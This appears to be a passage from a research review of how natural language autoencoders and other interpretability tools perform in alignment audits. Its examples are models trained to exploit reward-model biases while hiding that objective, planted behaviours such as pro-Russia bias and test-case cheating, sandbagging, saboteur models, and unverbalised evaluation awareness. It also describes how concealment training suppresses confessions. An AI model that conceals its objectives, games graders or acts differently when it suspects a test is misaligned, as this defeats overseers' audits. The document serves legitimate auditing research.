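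A more demanding test would address Šekrst and Geld's worry that the edit works like an instruction by checking whether one edit has all the consequences the belief should have. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a simpler idea. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in a model's state and asked about the capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to fit China. If editing "reward" to "penalty" changes a belief, Opus should also answer differently when asked which numbers earn a reward, and choose differently in a new task with the same rule.

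The J-lens only partly supported the NLA's account of this experiment. Anthropic had an automated investigator judge claims about Opus 4.6 using readings from either the J-lens or the NLA, taken from the same layer. For the odd-number experiment, the J-lens showed words such as "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive", and scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the NLA.

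The gap was also wide for the conversation that switched to Russian, where the J-lens, unlike the NLA, showed no specifically Russian words before the user mentioned vodka. The scoring treated the NLA study's findings as correct, so the J-lens lost points whenever it didn't confirm them. The J-lens may have missed ideas that no single word expresses, or the NLA may have drawn conclusions that Opus hadn't. This comparison can't show which happened.

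### Evaluation awareness in later system cards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said when they published their method in May 2026 that they planned to include NLA checks for unspoken awareness in future pre-release audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published later that month, reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how the model's outputs will be graded. It says these appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour but are trends worth watching. Its section on unspoken awareness of graders calls the evidence preliminary.

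Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, uses stronger language. It calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading significant, and says the model doesn't always put either into words. Neither card's executive summary names NLAs or gives a percentage for unspoken awareness. Both cards have sections on suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, an approach similar to the one that exposed blackmail in Sonnet 4.5.

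Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluations significantly more often than earlier models did. That complicates safety testing, but it gives researchers more transcripts in which the model says it suspects it is being tested. They could hide those statements from the investigators and measure how often an NLA detects the suspicion from activations just before the model states it.

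## Finding an objective planted in a model

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. This gives the researchers a known answer to check against, which they don't have for what a model's internal states represent. If investigators find the flaw more often with a reader than without one, the reader has helped them reach a true conclusion, even if many of its individual claims were false.

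### A flaw built on a fictional study

During training, a chatbot's responses usually get scores from a reward model, which has learned to predict what people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of being helpful. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits these mistakes and hides that it does so. They call its objective reward-model sycophancy.

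Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model trained in two stages. First, it read a large body of text that included fabricated documents about a fictional paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why.

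The other five preferences help to show whether the model learned an objective or only a list of habits. A model that seeks high scores has reason to act on five more preferences that it has only read about, but a model with 47 habits does not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B using a simpler kind of training. Their copy also acted on the five preferences they had held back, but a version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not.

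One of the invented preferences is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws in training, so hiding the objective also helps the model achieve it. Before concealment training, when a questioner asked the copy why it gave odds alongside percentages, its answer attributed this to biases in reward models and cited a study from Oxford. After the training, its answer was only that the format was helpful. The rate at which it revealed the objective fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew about it.

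The researchers therefore know why the model behaves oddly, and the copy's early confessions suggest that it had learned the explanation they planted. The explanation is also hard to guess, because the Oxford study doesn't exist.

### Human teams and the first agent

Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found its objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. A team with the data could find documents about the Oxford study without any insight into the model's internal state. Anthropic points out that in practice the data behind a flaw may be extremely rare, or there may be no particular data to find.

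Marks's team could sometimes get the model to reveal information about its objective without using the data or the activations. Training had taught the model to conceal the objective when it answered as an assistant, but when the team had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% of its continuations revealed information about the biases. If the continuations are independent, a set of ten would include at least one that did so about 70% of the time. The same method failed on the Llama copy, which suggests that small differences in concealment training can have a large effect.

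People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly and compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

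The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of investigations. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent investigations with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, so more attempts alone could explain the increase. The researchers developed the agent on this game, and they warn that its results may be unrepresentative.

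The agent's success again depended on training data, though less directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. They worry that the first sparse autoencoder was mainly a complicated way of searching the data.

### The same game with an NLA

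Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that contained nothing about the Oxford study. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the paper describing the original game. The agent could always talk to the flawed model. Depending on the condition, it could also use the NLA, the sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It had to report the root cause of the model's behaviour and as many individual oddities as it could find.

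A report won if it established that the model knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon. Noticing a biased behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough. A report could establish this knowledge by naming the study, finding the relevant training data, or showing that the model's internal state labelled its own behaviour as a case of such a bias.

In a typical successful run with only the NLA and conversation, the agent asked for something like a recipe, received a response that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on it. Some of the NLA's descriptions labelled the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

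According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The value of the NLA depended on which data the agent could search:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
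| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | No improvement, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| Data from every stage | More wins | No reliable improvement |

Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the data. Those with all the data seemed to assume that a flaw must come from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy.

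An auditor can run an agent with a 12% success rate more than once. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% for agents that succeed less than 3% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise a correct report among up to nine wrong ones.

The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual oddities the agent found. It mostly helped the agent connect an oddity it had already noticed to reward-model bias. That helps explain a flaw, but an investigator who never asks a medical question could still miss the model's reluctance to send people to a doctor.

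### The choice of layer

The NLA in the audit read a layer just before the middle of the model. The team chose this layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. The team usually trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model. The output of NLAs at that depth often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an audit using them would probably have missed the root cause.

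This is a serious qualification, because an investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The amount of training may matter too. When the team read the flawed model's state on nine prompts, mentions of reward models generally increased as the NLA trained, with a spike about halfway through that the team can't explain.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a partial remedy, an NLA whose verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once, while its reconstructor still rebuilds only one of those layers. This NLA was better than the standard design at naming planted secrets that were easier to read at an early layer, and it did about as well or better on other tests. It could still leave things out, because training rewards the verbalizer only for information that helps rebuild that one layer.

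### What the reader already knew

The NLA's training text didn't mention the Oxford study, but the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained extensively on documents about the study. The idea behind its phrase "known reward model biases" may have been present in the activation, or the activation may have contained only something about chocolate and the explanation may have come from the NLA's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that those weights contain implicit knowledge of the documents, and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge already in the flawed model.

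As with the replies in Russian, the discovery is useful whether the words came from memory or from the flawed model's internal states. But words from memory wouldn't show that those internal states represented reward models while the model wrote the recipe. The NLA's training might have worked partly by producing a copy that no longer concealed the objective, much as the third-person trick got around the concealment.

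Starting the NLA from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate these explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did something similar with models that play Taboo, applying verbalizers trained only on the original models to twelve altered copies. The verbalizers' descriptions included the secret word at 14–27% of the positions they read. The verbalizers couldn't have learned in training which word was secret, though they could sometimes have guessed it from hints in the text.

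The investigator and the grader weren't fully independent either, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reports and Claude Opus 4.6 graded them. They are less likely to share mistakes here than when describing neurons, because the grader had a fixed rubric based on what the researchers had planted. Every condition also used the same investigator and grader, so a generally lenient grader would have raised the success rate without the NLA too.

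The rubric is a bigger concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with the rubric from the earlier agent's audits, found that it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internal state, and added a clause to correct this. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus agreed with them. After that, the team froze the rubric and used it to grade all the reports. The clause is reasonable, since an investigator who reaches the right answer without the training data should get credit for it. But it applies mostly to the kind of evidence an NLA provides, and agreement on the reports used to tune the rubric doesn't show how well it grades new ones.

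A win also doesn't show how often the same method would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. If an NLA mentioned reward-model bias whenever any model added an odd ingredient to a recipe, it would be right about this model only because this model happens to have that objective. Running the audit on models with similar habits but no hidden objective would show how often the method gives false positives.

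*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's wider auditing process on three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide, and two benign models are too few to measure the false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of benign models would still clear both 49% of the time.

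### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A result from one flawed model may depend on how that model was made. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and by training on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to teach the models not to confess. The weaker method gave the models evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They trained a model for each of the four combinations for each of 14 behaviours, which made 56 models.

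An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. This is a much easier standard than the one in the NLA audit, so the success rates aren't comparable.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
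| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many openings of texts, which the target continues | 58.0% |
| Another model writes many contexts, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many prompts along with the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that looks for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
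| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's text. Tools that use its internal state, including Activation Oracles and sparse autoencoders, helped the agent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly less successful.

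A reader could still make a large difference in particular cases. For example, when a model had learned from documents to be sceptical of laws that regulate AI, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an Activation Oracle. With each of two text-only tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

*AuditBench* came out before Anthropic published its NLAs, so it doesn't test them. It does test Activation Oracles, but in a rather restrictive way. The oracle answered one standard question about activations from 50 fixed prompts, and the agent received the answers in bulk. An investigator who could choose both the activations and the questions might have learned more.

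### Useful evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to a language model and asked it to guess the behaviour, or asked a model that knew the behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on these tests didn't always help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

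Agents often didn't use a good tool they had. In two-thirds of the investigations where they could have the target continue a text, they never did. This explains much of the benefit of having another model write the inputs, since the agent then gets many results from a single request.

Other tools distracted the agent. A target steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Readers such as NLAs could cause the same problem, because an invented motive gives the agent a specific and believable lead.

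Even with good evidence, the agent might not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The feature's relevance is easier to see when you already know the answer. For the same reason, people who know what was planted may overestimate how much an NLA's description would have helped them find it.

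### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Researchers plant flaws so that they know what there is to find, but they ultimately want to find flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that the reward-model organism is a realistic stand-in for a model with such flaws. Real chatbots exploit the errors of reward models, for example by flattering users, and the organism's behaviour on the five held-back preferences suggests that it has a general objective. It also resists ordinary questioning, as a model with a real reason to hide its goals might.

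*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* makes a more general case for organisms whose training resembles the way a flaw could arise in practice, because roughly the same training should produce roughly the same internal representation of the flaw. The reward-model organism only partly meets this standard. Ordinary training could well reward a chatbot for exploiting errors, but it wouldn't first give the chatbot many documents that list those errors and explain why it should exploit them.

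Those documents probably make the organism easier for a reader to interpret. The NLA audit counts as a success only if the investigator shows that the model represents its own behaviour as a documented bias. A chatbot that learned to flatter because flattery scored well might have no such explanation in its activations, in which case even a perfect reader couldn't report one. But the training data of real models includes plenty of genuine research on the faults of chatbots, so some models might connect it with their own behaviour.

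*Auditing games for sandbagging* raises a similar doubt about detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. Some detection methods worked better on a model that probably had a stronger sense of itself as underperforming on purpose, and a model that does this outside an experiment might not think of itself that way. Readers that describe a model's internal state in words seem especially likely to depend on this kind of self-description.

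Planting a flaw may also leave unusually clear traces. *AuditBench* notes that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's state, whereas a flaw from ordinary training might be more spread out. Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide some evidence that narrow changes can be found without sophisticated readers. On models fine-tuned to give bad advice, a method that compares the altered and original activations without a trained reader did better on average than both Activation Oracles and NLAs.

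Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, since a model with a natural flaw may not have been trained to hide it. *AuditBench* planted the same behaviours using four training combinations, and the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% for the hardest combination to 51.3% for the easiest. A success rate that depends this much on the planting method can't be used to estimate how often an audit would catch a natural flaw. Comparisons between tools are more useful, but they should also hold across several kinds of training before anyone relies on them.

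An NLA helped explain the replies in Russian to English prompts, a flaw that nobody had planted, which shows that readers can be useful outside these games. But researchers tend to hear about such cases when the reader succeeds, and nobody knows how many unplanted flaws NLAs have missed.

Researchers can know the correct answer for some behaviours that nobody trained into the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives Qwen3-8B office tasks that are impossible because a tool is broken. Sometimes Qwen makes up the missing fact and doesn't say so. The researchers know the fact is invented, and NLA descriptions of the passage included phrases such as "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare NLA designs.

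In another of the researchers' tests, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the mark and ask again to find out whether it caused the error. A language model then has to work out from the NLA's description whether the mark caused the error. Performance improved early in the NLA's training but not afterwards, and the researchers' design changes didn't raise it much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the mark.
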